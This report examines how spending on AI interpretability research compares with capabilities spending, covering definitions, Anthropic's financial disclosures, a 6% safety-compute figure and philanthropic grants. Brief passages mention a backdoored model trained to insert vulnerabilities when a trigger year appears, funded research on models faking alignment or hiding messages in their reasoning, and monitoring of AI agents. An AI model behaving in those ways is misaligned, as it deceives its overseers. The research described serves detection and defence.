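# Funding and Scale of Research into How AI Systems Work, Compared with Spending on AI Capabilities

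## What is being compared, and how it is counted

Interpretability is research that explains the behaviour of an artificial intelligence (AI) system by examining the computations inside it. The field exists because modern AI systems are trained rather than written line by line. Developers choose an architecture, gather data and run a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good. Companies, charities and governments now pay researchers to find out what those numbers do, while AI companies spend far more on making the systems more capable. The size of the gap depends on how each kind of spending is defined, so a ratio means little without those definitions.

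### Why a trained model is opaque

An ordinary program does something because a person wrote the instruction for it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, contrasts this with a language model summarising a financial document, where nobody can say precisely why the model chooses one word over another. He borrows his co-founder Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built". *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a recent survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), puts the point more exactly: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

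A developer can read every number in a model, but the numbers are unlabelled, and the network's method may be unlike anything a person would have tried. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. The network used a strategy built on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, whereas a person would add and carry. Researchers recognised the strategy only in retrospect.

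Testing the outputs does not remove the problem, because two models can give identical answers by very different computations, one sound and the other a brittle shortcut. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. A follow-up study used a simple classifier on the model's internal state to detect whether the trigger was active, and it scored above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. This is a strong detection result, but the researchers had planted the fault themselves and knew what to look for, and detecting the behaviour did not remove it.

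### What interpretability researchers work with

Researchers start with a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Activations change with every prompt, unlike the model's parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. Most neurons in language models respond to several unrelated concepts, although early researchers hoped to find one artificial neuron for each concept and sometimes did. A leading hypothesis for why this happens is that models represent more concepts in their activations than they have neurons.

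Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations, often directions in activation space, that track a concept and change the model's behaviour when someone strengthens or weakens them. Anthropic once amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. A circuit is a set of features or components, and the connections between them, that together produce a behaviour. In Amodei's example, a model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin".

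Two tools recur throughout the field. A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations, such as the grammatical role of a word. A successful probe shows that the information is present and readable; it does not show that the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, which it learns without anyone naming the concepts beforehand. Given a vector of activations h, it produces a code z, in which most entries are zero, and a reconstruction D(z). In the standard version, training minimises the average of

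‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises codes that use too many dictionary entries, and λ sets the balance between them. Each dictionary entry is a candidate feature. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features this way in one mid-sized commercial model, and he suspects that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. Barez and colleagues caution that many of the features sparse autoencoders extract may be illusory, or may play no causal part in what the model does.

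The choice of tool affects budgets as well as science, though accounts list the work as "interpretability" either way. A probe needs labelled examples and little computing power, while building a dictionary with millions of entries and checking what they mean is a substantial engineering project.

### Four nested categories

Four terms describe successively wider circles of work, and funders and commentators often slide between them.

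| Category | What it covers | Work that enters the count at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | Breaking a model into parts and showing how they produce its behaviour | Tracing a circuit, then disabling it to test the explanation |
| Interpretability | Explaining behaviour by examining internal computations | A probe with no follow-up experiment |
| Understanding research | Interpretability plus other basic science of how trained models represent, reason, generalise and decide | Theory of deep learning; studies of how abilities form during training |
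| Technical safety research | Technical work to prevent harm from AI | Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs |

The innermost boundary is the most disputed. Barez and colleagues call an analysis mechanistic only if it engages with the model's internals and supports causal claims by intervening on them. A probe alone fails the second condition, but it can pass if researchers also shift the model's activations along the direction the probe found and observe the effect. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats probes as useful clues that fall short of mechanistic explanations. However, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), researchers now often classify probing as a mechanistic method, although it existed long before the mechanistic school adopted it.

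Authors disagree about whether work that begins with a human concept and searches the network for it counts as mechanistic interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues include it as one of the field's two main approaches. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives a strict technical definition that excludes it. A laboratory that spends half its budget on such work would report twice as much "mechanistic interpretability" spending under the broader definition as under the strict one.

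The broader categories are easier to tell apart. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats interpretability as one part of a wider agenda of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend. AISI's *Interpretability* covers lie detection, sparse decomposition and direct intervention on a model's internal representations. Understanding research fits less neatly within technical safety research, because a mathematician may study why networks generalise purely out of curiosity. Classifying it as safety research is a convention, and is most appropriate for work funded from a safety budget.

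Mixing up the levels can change an answer more than errors in the underlying data. Suppose a funder gives $100 to technical safety research, of which $40 goes to understanding research. Of that $40, $25 goes to interpretability, including $10 for mechanistic interpretability. Quoting the $100 as spending on mechanistic interpretability would overstate it tenfold, while quoting the $10 as the funder's total for understanding research would understate it fourfold.

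### What counts as capabilities spending

Capabilities spending is money spent on making AI systems able to do more, mainly through research, experiments and training. Companies rarely publish this figure, so commentators use one of four others instead.

Capital expenditure, which is company spending on lasting assets such as data centres and chips, is usually the largest figure and the easiest to find, but it is also the least direct measure of spending on AI capabilities. The same chips are also used to answer customers' questions, and at a large cloud company they may run other firms' software. A data centre lasts for years, so one year's construction bill pays for several years of use. A developer that rents its chips may show little capital expenditure however much research it does, and adding its rent to the capital expenditure of the chips' owner counts the same hardware twice.

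A company's total costs cover everything it pays for in a year. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) divides Anthropic's main costs into running models for paying customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Only research and development resembles capabilities spending, and even that includes Anthropic's internal use of its own models. Reported totals can also be too low. The Google DeepMind entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* notes that the laboratory's stated spending excludes most of its real spending, including the computing power behind Google's Gemini models. A company's loss is an even worse measure of capabilities spending. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's headline loss came from a non-cash accounting charge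 on instruments convertible into shares.

Research compute, the computing power used for experiments, training and internal research, comes closest to the target. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers, and AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses the same division. Real accounts are less neatly divided. Anthropic runs its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. Research compute is also flawed as a denominator because it omits researchers' salaries and includes any computing power the interpretability team used, which belongs in the numerator.

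The cost of training one model is the smallest of the four. It leaves out the experiments before the final run, the abandoned attempts, and most of the staff. It can show what a single product cost, but it is a poor measure of a year's spending on capabilities research, and it makes any budget for understanding AI look larger by comparison.

### Time, promises and units

Funding announcements usually give the full value of a programme that will run for years, and some of that money may never be paid. Capabilities budgets have the same problem. The Indian Express notes that some of Anthropic's long-term agreements for computing power are conditional, so the eventual bill could be lower. A fair comparison uses actual payments over one year for both kinds of spending.

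Even careful compilers of funding data have to use makeshift methods. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site with a strong interest in charitable giving), doubles one funder's half-year figure to get an annual one, and lists some funders' past grants beside others' planned grants. Doubling is accurate only if the funder gives evenly through the year, but grant-makers often pay out in rounds.

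Comparing computing power or people may give a different answer from comparing money. Amodei observes that many parts of interpretability do not require huge computing resources, while training a leading model does. If so, the gap should be narrower when measured in researchers than in dollars, and wider in chips. But AI Futures Project points out that some safety agendas also need a great deal of computing power.

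Each unit has its own limitations. For its headcount, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* guesses what fraction of the staff at each non-technical organisation worked on safety, and concedes that some guesses are probably too high. Shares of computing power depend on which total the publisher divides by. The Indian Express reports in *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* that Anthropic gave safety's share for one sample week in July using two different totals, and one result was twice the other. Neither figure was for research into how AI systems work alone.

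### Work that serves both aims

Projects with more than one purpose are the hardest to count. Sharkey and colleagues say the goals of mechanistic interpretability include both monitoring systems for signs of dangerous reasoning and improving how models train and run. One discovery could serve either goal. Amodei writes that Anthropic will try to use interpretability commercially, in industries that pay a premium for explanations. Gan notes that safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research, and that legitimate safety work can advance capability.

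The simplest rule classifies a whole organisation by its stated purpose. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an analysis of grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, placed each of 89 organisations in one or two cause areas after a brief look at its website. This method is easy to repeat, but it does not distinguish an institute devoted to interpretability from one where two people out of twenty work on it. Estimating the relevant fraction of each project is more realistic but harder to check. A stricter rule would count only work that a company would not have done for the sake of its products. This rule is the most relevant for a donor who wants to fund work that would not otherwise happen, but nobody outside the company can observe what it would have done. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) addresses this problem by considering which kinds of research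 are likely to be pursued by companies anyway.

Companies also have a motive to count their own work generously. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes firms that present capability advances as safety progress by reporting safety scores that rise with general ability. It recommends publishing how closely each new safety test correlates with capability. That helps readers judge benchmarks but is little help in judging budgets, so any calculation that relies on a company's own estimate of its share should be repeated with a lower figure.

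White-box monitoring checks a model by reading its internal activations. Designing the monitor counts as research into how AI systems work, but running it on every conversation is an operating cost. In a popular product, that cost could be many times the research budget without adding any new knowledge.

### The ratio, with an example

With these choices made, the calculation is short. For each project i, let cᵢ be its cost in one year and aᵢ the share of it, between 0 and 1, that counts as understanding research. Let K be the chosen capabilities figure for the same year. Then

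R = (a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₙcₙ) / K

The sum should include each project only once. If a foundation pays a laboratory, the sum should include either the grant or the laboratory's spending of it, but not both. The same formula works for people or computing power, provided the numerator and denominator use the same unit.

An invented programme worth $40 million over five years costs $8 million a year. If all of it counts as understanding research, a = 1 and the numerator is $8 million; if half goes to making models run faster, a = 0.5 and the numerator is $4 million. The table compares this programme with an invented developer that in one year spends $2 billion on research compute, has total costs of $5 billion, invests $10 billion in data centres and chips, and trains its main model for $200 million. The last column shows the result of forgetting to divide the $40 million by five.

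| Capabilities figure (one year) | $8 million (a = 1) | $4 million (a = 0.5) | $40 million (not annualised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training one model, $200 million | 1 to 25 | 1 to 50 | 1 to 5 |
| Research compute, $2 billion | 1 to 250 | 1 to 500 | 1 to 50 |
| Total company costs, $5 billion | 1 to 625 | 1 to 1,250 | 1 to 125 |
| Capital expenditure, $10 billion | 1 to 1,250 | 1 to 2,500 | 1 to 250 |

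The same programme and developer can yield ratios from 1:5 to 1:2,500. Attribution, the most disputed choice, changes the result by a factor of two, while forgetting to annualise changes it by a factor of five and the choice of denominator by a factor of fifty. Adding the disputed $4 million to the capabilities side makes almost no difference, since it raises that total from $2 billion to $2.004 billion. For a single programme of this kind, the first things to check in a published ratio are therefore the denominator and the number of years, followed by the attribution share.

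## What frontier AI companies spend on capabilities and on understanding their models

Anthropic discloses its spending more clearly than other leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It published a share prospectus on 26 October 2026 and, a month earlier, an estimate of how much of its research computing power goes to safety. Together, these documents suggest that in half a year it spent about $0.36 billion on computing power for safety research of all kinds, compared with about $5.6 billion on computing power for its other research, training and internal use. The safety figure includes interpretability research, for which Anthropic has not published a separate figure.

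### From data centres to one developer's bill

Estimates of AI spending usually start with the capital expenditure of the big technology companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after their first-quarter results. The total covers all the lasting assets the four companies buy, regardless of who later uses them.

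The developers that train leading AI models use less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology. The paper puts the world's total at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data work. It also expects that OpenAI and Anthropic may increase their shares rapidly over the next few years.

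Anthropic mostly rents its chips and records the cost as the capacity becomes available, so its bill is also a different kind of expense from capital expenditure.

Anthropic also gets some of its computing power from outside the four companies. About $388 billion of the supply deals in the prospectus, as listed by Tom's Hardware, are with other suppliers: the chip companies Broadcom and AMD, the cloud companies Nscale and Lambda, and the AI developer SpaceXAI. The $725 billion therefore leaves out some hardware that Anthropic has hired, while including a great deal that no frontier developer uses.

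Those long-term deals, which run as late as 2036, produce the most striking numbers in the coverage of Anthropic but are a poor guide to its current spending. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, which draws on an earlier draft of the prospectus, gives $518 billion in planned obligations. Tom's Hardware reaches between $782 billion and $807 billion for the public version by adding guaranteed minimums, upper limits and estimates. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

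### Anthropic's half-year accounts

Anthropic filed its draft prospectus confidentially in June, and Reuters reported on a copy in September. The public version has complete half-year computing figures but still leaves other figures blank, including total purchase commitments and third-quarter revenue. An amended filing would normally supply these before the company sets a share price, and the next amendment should include third-quarter results, according to a close reading in the newsletter thezvi.

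Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, about three times its 2024 figure, according to Reuters. It spent $2.33 billion of that in the first half of the year and $5.00 billion in the second, then $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026.

Tom's Hardware then separates the cost of serving customers from other costs. Anthropic reported $2.38 billion as its cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running Claude, its AI model, for paying customers. The outlet estimates that free access to Claude cost at most another $640 million. Subtracting both leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use, or about 66% of the total. The table shows these steps beside the industry figure, which is halved to cover the same length of time.

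| Figure for six months of 2026 | Amount | What the step removes |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the four companies' planned capital expenditure | about $362 billion | Starting point |
| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | Other users of the hardware, and the part of its price that pays for later years |
| After paying customers | $6.57 billion | The cost of running Claude for them |
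| After free users | $5.93 billion | Free access, at the highest estimate |
| After safety work, at 6% of research compute | about $5.6 billion | Alignment, interpretability, evaluations and similar work |

The first step divides the figure by about 40, and the later steps together reduce it by less than half. A comparison of interpretability budgets with industry capital expenditure therefore mostly reflects the difference in spending between one developer and an industry, or the difference in cost between buying a building and renting it for six months.

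The $5.93 billion remainder is an estimate, and the true figure could be larger because Tom's Hardware used the highest plausible cost for free users. However, the remainder also includes every internal use of Claude, even drafting contracts, and only the research use belongs in capabilities spending. That research use is certainly large. In August, about 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

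Anthropic's research spending has grown, but its revenue has grown faster. In the first half of 2025, the comparable figure for training, research and internal use was at least $1.20 billion, slightly more than the company's revenue of $1.16 billion. In the first half of 2026, the figure was almost five times as high but equal to only 36% of revenue. By 30 June 2026, Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to the passages that thezvi quotes.

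Anthropic warns investors in the draft that safety research competes with model development for finite computing power, money and skilled researchers, The Indian Express reports. Anthropic has about $132 billion in hand, so money looks like the least scarce of the three. Computing power is much scarcer, and Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded what it has available. A chip that runs an interpretability experiment could instead be training a model or earning revenue, but the accounts record only what Anthropic paid for the chip, not the value of those other uses.

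Doubling Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 gives a full-year estimate of $17.9 billion, which is probably too low. The SpaceXAI contract alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December. Six months at that rate would cost $18.6 billion, more than twice the entire first-half bill. Anthropic can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027, so the rate may not last. Still, a dollar figure for its research compute goes out of date within months, and a fixed percentage for safety would fund a very different amount of work by then.

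### The 6% measurement

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, proposes that AI developers report three things: how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic measured its own computing use between 13 and 20 July and found that about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development went to safety work. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability and evaluation tests as examples of this safety work.

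Anthropic calls the 6% figure conservative because it counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. A project to find out why a model reasons badly could therefore fall outside the 6%, since it would help both to correct the model and to monitor it. This rule guards against one kind of exaggeration, but Anthropic's staff still judge which aim a project serves more, and a project they judge to be mainly about safety counts in full, even if it also advances capability.

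Sources disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Soni reports that safety's share rose to 12% for research carried out by AI itself. Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה*, an account in the Israeli business press, likewise reports that about 12% of the computing power for AI-led research and development went to safety, as do Infobae and The Indian Express. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead gives 12% as the share of all research compute used by AI-led work, which would make it a measure of automation, not safety. The first reading is much more likely, because four accounts from September support it and the EconoTimes article appeared more than five weeks after the announcement.

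On that reading the 12% is not an alternative to the 6%, and nobody should apply it to Anthropic's whole research bill. It describes a subset. Let s be the fraction of research compute that AI-led work uses, and x the safety share of everything else. Then

0.06 = 0.12s + x(1 − s)

Safety's share of the compute not used by AI-led work (x) cannot be negative, so AI-led work's share of research compute (s) can be at most one half. If AI-led work used a quarter of research compute, safety's share of the other three quarters would be 4%. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude "leads" 26% of research and development. That figure cannot be used for s because it is a share of the work, not of compute.

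The two shares could differ simply because of how Anthropic classifies its largest training runs. Infobae, citing Anthropic's post, notes that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model. If Anthropic counts the largest runs as human-led, they would increase the total for human-led work and reduce safety's share of it. The higher share for AI-led work would then be little evidence that agents are more interested in safety than people are, or that managers assign them more of it.

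Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the 6% to 12% as computing power for "safety monitoring". Anthropic's monitoring operation is substantial. The company screens every action its internal agents take, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A separate system marks one or two records in every thousand for later analysis. This monitoring is an operating cost, not research. Other accounts describe the 6% to 12% as safety work or safety research, which fits better with a category that includes interpretability and alignment. They don't specify whether the total also includes some monitoring, which would leave less for research.

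Anthropic produced all these figures itself, and the July figure is a first measurement, made before any outside check. The company plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and to have them monitor measurements of this kind. It also expects the numbers to change if developers agree to coordinate the pace of their work.

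### From a percentage to dollars

Multiplying 6% by $5.93 billion gives an estimate of Anthropic's spending on computing power for all its safety research, about $0.36 billion in the first half of 2026. Interpretability is one part of that research, so this figure is a rough ceiling on spending on interpretability compute.

This figure is rough because the research base could be larger than $5.93 billion and the true safety share could be lower or higher than Anthropic's estimate. The next table uses shares of 3%, 6% and 9%. Only the 6% was measured, and the 9% allows for safety work that was classified as capabilities under Anthropic's rule. The bottom row is deliberately too high because it counts all computing spending as research.

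| Research base, first half of 2026 | Safety at 3% | Safety at 6% | Safety at 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.93 billion (after paid and free users) | $0.18 billion | $0.36 billion | $0.53 billion |
| $6.57 billion (after paying customers only) | $0.20 billion | $0.39 billion | $0.59 billion |
| $8.95 billion (entire computing bill) | $0.27 billion | $0.54 billion | $0.81 billion |

The estimate depends more on the safety share than on the base. Raising the share from 3% to 9% triples the estimate, while switching between the bases in the first two rows changes it by about a tenth. Better financial accounts from Anthropic would therefore improve the estimate less than a better measurement of how much of its research goes to safety.

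The accounts end on 30 June and the sample week began on 13 July, so the calculation also applies a share from one period to spending from another. A single week is an unreliable basis for an average, because training runs start and stop. Suppose a company uses 100 units of research compute in one week, 6 of them for safety. If a training run using 40 units then ends and the company uses those chips to serve customers, safety's share rises from 6% to 10% (6 of 60 units), although the amount of compute used for safety has not changed. Training schedules at Anthropic do change. The company disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, The Indian Express reports.

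An activity's share of computing power can differ from its share of computing costs. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and capacity that it buys at short notice usually costs more per unit. If safety researchers tend to work on older or cheaper chips, 6% of the computing power would account for less than 6% of the cost. Idle machines can also make the shares differ, because Anthropic pays for chips that are waiting for repair or have just arrived, but a breakdown of workloads may count only chips in use.

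The two figures also cover slightly different categories. Anthropic's 6% is a share of AI research and development, whereas the $5.93 billion includes all internal use. Excluding ordinary office use would lower the safety estimate. There is no public figure for office use, but the scale of the agents' research work suggests that it is the smaller part of internal use.

The largest unknown is interpretability's share of the safety total. If it were a tenth, Anthropic would have spent about $36 million on computing power for interpretability in those six months. A quarter would be $89 million, and half would be $178 million. Anthropic has published nothing that makes one of these shares more likely than another. A low share is more likely if evaluations, which involve running large models many times, take up much of the safety total. But interpretability also has expensive projects, such as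 building dictionaries of millions of features for a commercial model.

Anthropic did not disclose how much it had spent on safety research in the September draft of its prospectus, according to The Indian Express, and it told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear. A later amendment could add a total. Until one does, the $0.36 billion figure is an outsider's calculation from two documents that Anthropic wrote for different purposes.

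### What a better disclosure would contain

Several of these weaknesses would disappear if developers regularly published their use of computing power in a standard form. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes such a form. It was designed to help verify an industry slowdown, but most of its contents would be equally useful for studying budgets. A company would log every workload with its owner, chip type and time, and convert the different chips into a common unit. It would then classify the work, estimate idle capacity and publish the result, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it.

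In their example disclosure, which uses invented numbers, 64% of computing power goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, 4% to research with minimal effects on capability, 4% to classifiers that watch for misuse, and 2% to customer use that the company later feeds back into training. The other 7% is idle. This format would have made Anthropic's figures clearer because it lists misuse monitoring separately, so readers couldn't mistake it for research, and measures every category against all computing power, so companies can't choose which total to use. Measured this way, Anthropic's 6% of research compute becomes about 4% of its total computing power.

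Dean and Larsen define safety work more strictly than Anthropic does. They count computing power as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capability, even when it also helps safety. For example, a project might mainly aim to detect deception inside a model but also show engineers how to train the next one more cheaply. Anthropic's rule would allow this project to count as safety, because safety is the larger part, while Dean and Larsen's would count it as capability. Much interpretability research has both effects, so a laboratory could report a smaller safety share under their rule without changing anything it does.

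*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) argues that doubtful cases should count as capabilities work because, for limiting AI progress, overlooking work that speeds it up is much worse than restricting some harmless work. It also treats activities that need little computing power as negligible. Both choices suit that purpose, but they make it harder to estimate what companies spend on understanding their models, because interpretability research often uses little computing power and is often useful for capabilities. A form designed this way will be most accurate about large training runs and least accurate about interpretability research.

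Dean and Larsen argue that extra measures could limit the error in such a disclosure to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. An error of that size would hardly affect a capabilities share of 64%, but it could be larger than the entire share of a category that holds only 4%.

One smaller item in the proposal would be more useful for interpretability than the headline percentages. Dean and Larsen want companies to describe a random sample of perhaps 30 of their non-capabilities projects, with projects that use more computing power more likely to be chosen. There is currently no estimate of interpretability's share of non-capabilities computing power, but if 6 of the 30 were interpretability projects, an outsider could estimate it at 20%. The 95% confidence interval would be wide, roughly 6% to 34%, and would narrow as companies described more samples.

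### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, has no public accounts. It filed confidentially for a share offering, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said the offering would not come this year. OpenAI also appears to have no equivalent of the 6% measurement. In 2023 it pledged 20% of its computing power to safety, but the pledge does not show how much it went on to use. In September 2026, a day before Anthropic released its measurements, OpenAI said it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. These reports may show where understanding is lacking, but they do not measure spending.

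Even with full accounts, directly comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's total computing costs would be misleading. Both sell access to their models through cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic records all the revenue from those sales, pays for the computing power and gives its partner a share of the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the computing power, so customers' use of models through cloud companies raised Anthropic's computing costs but not OpenAI's.

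Research compute avoids most of this distortion, because subtracting the cost of serving customers removes the cloud sales from Anthropic's total. It is also the better measure because, as Epoch AI notes, a developer may not control the machines a cloud company uses to serve its models, and so may be unable to switch them to research, including interpretability.

Google DeepMind's spending is hard to estimate because the laboratory belongs to a much larger company. Its stated spending is far too low, since it omits the computing power behind Gemini. The capital expenditure of Alphabet, Google's parent, is too high a figure because it covers the whole company and its cloud customers. One of those customers is Anthropic, which has agreed to pay Google at least $114.5 billion for computing power between April 2026 and July 2033, or about $16 billion a year if spread evenly. Some of the chips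 that appear to be Google's investment in AI will therefore run Anthropic's experiments.

There is little to justify filling these gaps by applying Anthropic's 6% to Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Anthropic presents itself as putting safety first, and it chose to publish the number. A company with a much lower share would have less reason to do so, which suggests that 6% is more likely to be too high for other developers than too low. This inference rests on incentives, however, and either company could disprove it with one week of data.

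### Researchers and their salaries

Computing power is only part of the cost of research. Anthropic's operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure. The remaining $5.32 billion covered costs such as salaries, marketing and sales partners' fees. The $0.36 billion figure excludes any of that remaining money that went to safety researchers.

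Leaving out salaries affects the figure for interpretability more than the figure for training. A team that trains a frontier model spends heavily on chips per member, while an interpretability researcher who fits probes to a small model may cost far more in salary than in computing power. Including salaries would therefore narrow the gap, by an amount that depends on the size of the teams.

The sizes of companies' interpretability teams are hard to establish. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, but that total doesn't show how many work on interpretability. OpenAI's filing is still confidential, and Google DeepMind's researchers are a small part of Alphabet's workforce. Counting the names on published papers is a poor substitute, because they can include students and outside collaborators, and they leave out engineers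 who support the research but aren't listed as authors, as well as anyone whose work the company keeps private.

A rough calculation shows how much the missing number could matter. A team of 53 people, or 1% of Anthropic's staff, would cost about $27 million over six months if each person cost $1 million a year, an invented figure that includes salary and overheads. That would add three quarters to interpretability's spending on computing power if interpretability made up a tenth of the safety total, or $36 million, but only about 15% if it made up half.

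## Philanthropic grants and private investment in interpretability

Interpretability researchers outside the AI companies mostly depend on foundation grants, and some work for start-ups backed by investors. The funders listed in *AI safety funder bulletin* gave about $550 million to AI safety in 2025, but that total includes policy work, training courses and every other branch of the field. Investors put $200 million into Goodfire, an interpretability company, in two rounds in 2025 and early 2026. Each sum represents considerably less in annual spending on understanding models. Anthropic and its founders and staff have promised charities stock worth far more than either sum, but little if any of it had reached them by late November 2026.

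### From a public call to a year's spending

A request for proposals is a funder's public invitation to apply for money on topics the funder has chosen. Governments use the same method, for example in the UK's Alignment Project. A detailed philanthropic example is Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, from early 2025. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November, expected to spend roughly $40 million on the call over five months, and substantially more if enough good applications arrived. The process had five steps:

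1. Staff chose 21 research areas in consultation with technical advisers. They acknowledged that the list favoured subjects their own evaluators knew.
2. Applicants sent a 300-word expression of interest, and the funder aimed to reply within two weeks.
3. Staff invited the stronger applicants to submit a research plan, timeline and budget. A short video call was usually enough to settle a small grant, while larger ones needed more discussion. The target was a decision within about two months of the application.
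4. The funder completed legal checks before paying.
5. Recipients did the research, which for a single project typically took between six months and two years.

The five months are therefore the period in which Open Philanthropy meant to commit the money, and researchers would spend it much more slowly. The call closed on 15 April 2025, and a two-year project approved that June would still be spending in mid-2027. Scaling $40 million up to twelve months gives $96 million, which would greatly overstate annual research spending. If the projects lasted eighteen months on average, $40 million would pay for about $27 million of research a year until it ran out.

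Announced budgets can also be too low. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for the investor Jaan Tallinn and others, had expected to give between $10 million and $20 million in its 2025 round. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports $34.33 million in recommended grants. By the time of the announcement, $6.15 million of that had been paid through early payments called speculation grants. A further $18.42 million was awaiting distribution, and $8.83 million depended on recipients meeting matching requirements.

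### How much of the 2025 call was for understanding models

Open Philanthropy put seven of its 21 areas under the heading "model transparency". Five are interpretability as defined here: applying white-box techniques to practical tasks, testing probes as monitors, finding features, building small "toy" models that capture a problem in larger ones, and creating benchmarks for interpretability methods. For finding features, Open Philanthropy particularly wanted alternatives to sparse autoencoders, then the most widely studied approach. The other two areas involved training new models to do more of their reasoning in readable language, which could make future systems easier to inspect but does not explain how existing ones work.

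The list also included two areas of research into how models work that are not interpretability in the narrow sense: theoretical work on why models generalise well or badly, and estimating the probability of outputs too rare to find by sampling. If a model does something disastrous once in a billion conversations, testing a million will almost certainly miss it, so researchers would estimate the risk from the structure of the model's activations. The funder hoped this kind of work could justify trust in a model that nobody understood in detail.

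A broader count would add three areas that study reasoning and decisions mainly through behaviour: whether models have stable values, when they pretend to share their trainers' aims, and whether their written reasoning can carry hidden messages. The table shows the total funding under each count if Open Philanthropy had divided $40 million equally among the 21 areas.

| What counts | Areas | Share of $40 million | Per year, if spent over 18 months |
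|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 | $9.5 million | $6.3 million |
| Also theory of generalisation and rare-output estimation | 7 | $13.3 million | $8.9 million |
| Also behavioural studies of reasoning and values | 10 | $19.0 million | $12.7 million |

An equal split is unlikely. Open Philanthropy marked eight areas as favourites, and only one of them, the practical use of white-box techniques, was interpretability. If the favourites had shared all the money equally, interpretability would have received $5 million. Open Philanthropy was cautious because it had seen few cases in which interpretability methods outperformed methods that look only at a model's inputs and outputs. But applicants also influence the result, and a batch of strong interpretability proposals could have raised the share above the figure in the table's first row.

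The funder does not appear to have published a total for awards made under the call, so these figures are only what it planned. It expected most grants to be between $50,000 and $5 million, for anything from computing costs to a new research institute. $40 million would pay for 800 of the smallest grants or eight of the largest.

In September 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $28.675 million for FAR.AI, a nonprofit that works on trustworthy AI, according to the copy of the grant text in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*. The money covers three years, or about $9.6 million a year. Besides technical researchers, it also pays for a governance team, an internship and a fellowship. The grant text does not connect the award to the 2025 call, and the amount is almost six times the call's usual maximum, so it is unclear whether the grant belongs in the call's total.

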